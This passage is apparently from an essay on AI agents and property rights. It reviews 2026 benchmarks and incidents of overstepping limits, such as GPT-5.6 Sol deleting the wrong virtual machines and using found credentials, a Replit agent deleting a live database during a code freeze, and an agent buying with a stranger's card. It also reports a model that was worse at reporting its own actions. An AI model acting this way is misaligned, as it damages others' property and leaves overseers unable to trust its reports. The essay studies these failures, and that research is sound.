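Most other tests check whether an agent stays within its user's instructions. They provide less evidence of how agents treat strangers' property, because the files involved are often the user's own, and an agent that sold the tenant's bicycle on Clara's orders might pass. They are more useful for studying how agents interpret consent.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

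GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted the tasks, using three agent programs and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, program and effort.

Overall, agents overstepped their limits at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). If they overstepped mainly because the limits took a long time to work out, extra reasoning should have helped. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

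Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The simulated user refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions, which may explain part of the difference. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares explicit limits with limits that agents had to infer. In one task, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a company's live passwords. Each task had one version that stated what the user had agreed to and one that did not. The table gives the results for 76 such pairs in the coding program Claude Code.

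| Model | Overstepped with the statement | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Stating the limits had a much smaller effect in a broader set of tasks that also varied the wording, the files and other features. For GLM-4.6, the effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. So stating the limits helps, but perhaps not by much in an ordinary mix of tasks.

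The measured rates also depend on what researchers count as overstepping. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. In the first study, Sonnet 4.6 had overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in a rival program, OpenHands. In *SNARE*, the figures were 19.6% and 42.8%, which reverses the ranking. *SNARE* counted every file that an agent added or deleted unasked, even if the user might have welcomed the change, and devoted more runs to the kinds of task that had already caused trouble. Its overall rate therefore measures how often researchers can provoke overstepping, not how often it happens in normal use.

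### Machines 5, 6 and 7

Agents have also done damage outside benchmarks. Hyrax (2026) recounts a case from the system card, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6. During internal testing, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In another case, it found login details in a hidden folder and used them without permission.

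OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to the model's assumption that it may do anything not "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This reverses the exclusion rule, as does letting crawlers enter sites that have no robots.txt file.

In the other well-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to an incident record that Qu, Liu and colleagues cite, the agent destroyed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

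Newer models don't necessarily do better. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and at reporting what it had done.

### Why agents crossed the line

An agent can fail to respect an ownership or access limit because it doesn't know the rule, misjudges where the limit is, misreads consent, or knows all this and proceeds anyway. These failures roughly match the four conditions for using property as a boundary.

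The tests give little evidence that agents don't know the rule. The strongest is GPT-5.6's assumption that anything not forbidden is allowed, but the model may know that people mustn't delete each other's work and still fail to apply that rule to the machines it is working with.

More often, agents misjudge where a limit lies. The agents that used unlabelled logins mostly made this mistake, though they often had a clue in a username that didn't match the user's name. In a simpler case, GPT-5.6 erased some users' entire home folders while trying to change a setting for temporary files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it had happened in a handful of cases.

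*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that got clear consent for a destructive action from someone who had no right to give it. The agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. Another person, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a password secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with Natalie's approval it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail.

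The deleted virtual machines are harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol may have misread consent by taking permission to delete three machines as permission to delete any three similar ones. Or it may have understood that the permission didn't cover machines 5, 6 and 7 and deleted them anyway to finish the job. In the Replit case, it looks more like the agent knowingly broke a limit, because a code freeze is a plain instruction, but the incident record that Qu, Liu and colleagues cite doesn't show what the agent had understood.

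Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, offer better evidence that agents sometimes take an action despite having read information that forbids it. They built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as a message from the owner, that determined whether an action was allowed. Four models still took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs after reading that fact. This does not prove deliberate disobedience, since a model can read a fact and give it too little weight.

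In one run with owners' names in brackets, DeepSeek bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card, although the notes named the login's owner. It passed all nine checks of whether it had completed the task. The information was available, so better notice in the legal sense would not have helped. Naming owners within the sentences nearly eliminated misuse, which points to inattention rather than an intention to use someone else's money.

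Findings about legibility and compliance are therefore hard to separate. Adding owners' names or stating limits improved results, but those experiments mainly concern legibility. The agents had little reason to use others' property or exceed the limits, since in both cases they could finish the task without doing so. The experiments did not test whether a clear label would restrain an agent that could succeed only by using someone else's property.

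### Amazon and its customers

Even when an agent reads every message correctly, two people with plausible claims can disagree about its access. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser. The assistant logs into customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them, with the customers' permission but without Amazon's (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

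A federal court in California barred Perplexity's AI assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that ban. The main statute punishes "whoever" gains access to a protected computer without permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court took "whoever" to mean a person and regarded the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's browser, and only the browser communicated with Amazon, so on that view the customer had used Amazon's computers.

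Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The court ruled on who had gained access. It did not decide whether a customer's consent is enough to admit an agent that Amazon has refused. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and that they left open both Amazon's terms of service and tort claims. Amazon may therefore be able to enforce its refusal through its contract with customers.

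Property law usually answers this kind of question, as it did for the courier at the tenant's door. But each site writes its own terms for online accounts, so they lack the fixed features of a property form. An agent can't infer from the word "account" whether the holder may let it in.

Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, settles only part of the question. The American *Restatement* that Zhang and colleagues quote describes an agent as acting on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. This helps decide whether Clara authorised a purchase, but she cannot give an agent a permission she lacks herself. The *Restatement* also assumes that both principal and agent are persons. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit and treat AI agents as tools, Clara could be responsible for purchases she never meant to authorise.

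In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder can use an agent. They compare three answers in an economic model, assuming that the agent does only what the account holder could already do by hand.

- **The site decides.** It can protect its security and other customers' privacy, but it can also block useful agents once people have invested in them, or demand a share of the gains. Fewer people then invest.
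- **The account holder decides.** This encourages investment, but some of the risks fall on the site and on other people, so agents' makers spend too little on safety.
- **The site must admit certified agents.** To qualify, an agent needs its user's explicit permission, which the user can withdraw, and has to keep records and limit how many requests it makes. The site can refuse any other agent.

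Zhang and Xu prefer certification. Their simulations illustrate the argument but use assumed values, so they don't show that certification would work better in practice. Certification would, however, give agents a standard answer about whose consent counts. Somebody would have to pay for the certificates and check them, much as somebody would have to run a registry for Nora's bronzes.

### Testing standard forms on agents

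None of these studies varies whether the right itself is standard. The study by So and colleagues changed the label on a login, but each login belonged to one person. No agent had to distinguish a lease from a pledge, or either from a newly invented right.

A test could give an agent a warehouse of 100 items to manage, with a short title document for each. Each agent would receive a randomly chosen version of the documents, just as villages in Benin were chosen by lottery to get land titles.

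| Version | What the documents contain |
|---|---|
| Standard | Familiar forms under their usual names, such as "lease" and "pledge" |
| Renamed | The same rights under invented names, with full definitions |
| Altered | Familiar names with one term changed, such as a "lease" that lets its holder sell |
| Open | Standard rights in 90 items and newly invented rights in the other ten |

The documents in all versions would need to be the same length, so that agents with standard forms didn't do better only because they had less to read. The renamed version would show whether familiarity matters when the legal content is identical. The altered version would test Merrill and Smith's false pound. Like the proposed experiment with watches, the open version would show whether invented rights made the 90 ordinary items harder to deal with. The measures here would be mistakes and computing time.

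To separate legibility from compliance, researchers could give the same documents to two copies of a model. One would answer questions about who may sell each item and who has to agree. The other would have a job, such as raising $500 by selling things. The user's own goods would be worth more than $500 in half the runs and less in the rest, where the agent could reach the target only by selling someone else's. A wrong answer from the first copy would indicate a problem with legibility. If the first copy answered correctly and the second sold the item without permission, the problem would more likely be compliance, though an agent busy with a task might also overlook something it would notice if asked.

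Other agents would play passers-by, told to clear an aisle but to move only things their user owned outright. As with the watches, the form of other people's rights should make little difference to them.

Researchers would need about 900 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 15%. Four groups would require 3,600 runs per model, which is feasible since Zhang and colleagues ran 6,864 in total.

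If agents understood the renamed rights as well as the standard ones, the closed list would do little to help them understand rights, at least those with clear definitions. If they understood the renamed rights less well, it would probably be because they were familiar with the old forms. A form that a legislature added next year might then be as unfamiliar to existing models as a right invented by an owner, until developers trained them on it or gave them the statute to read.
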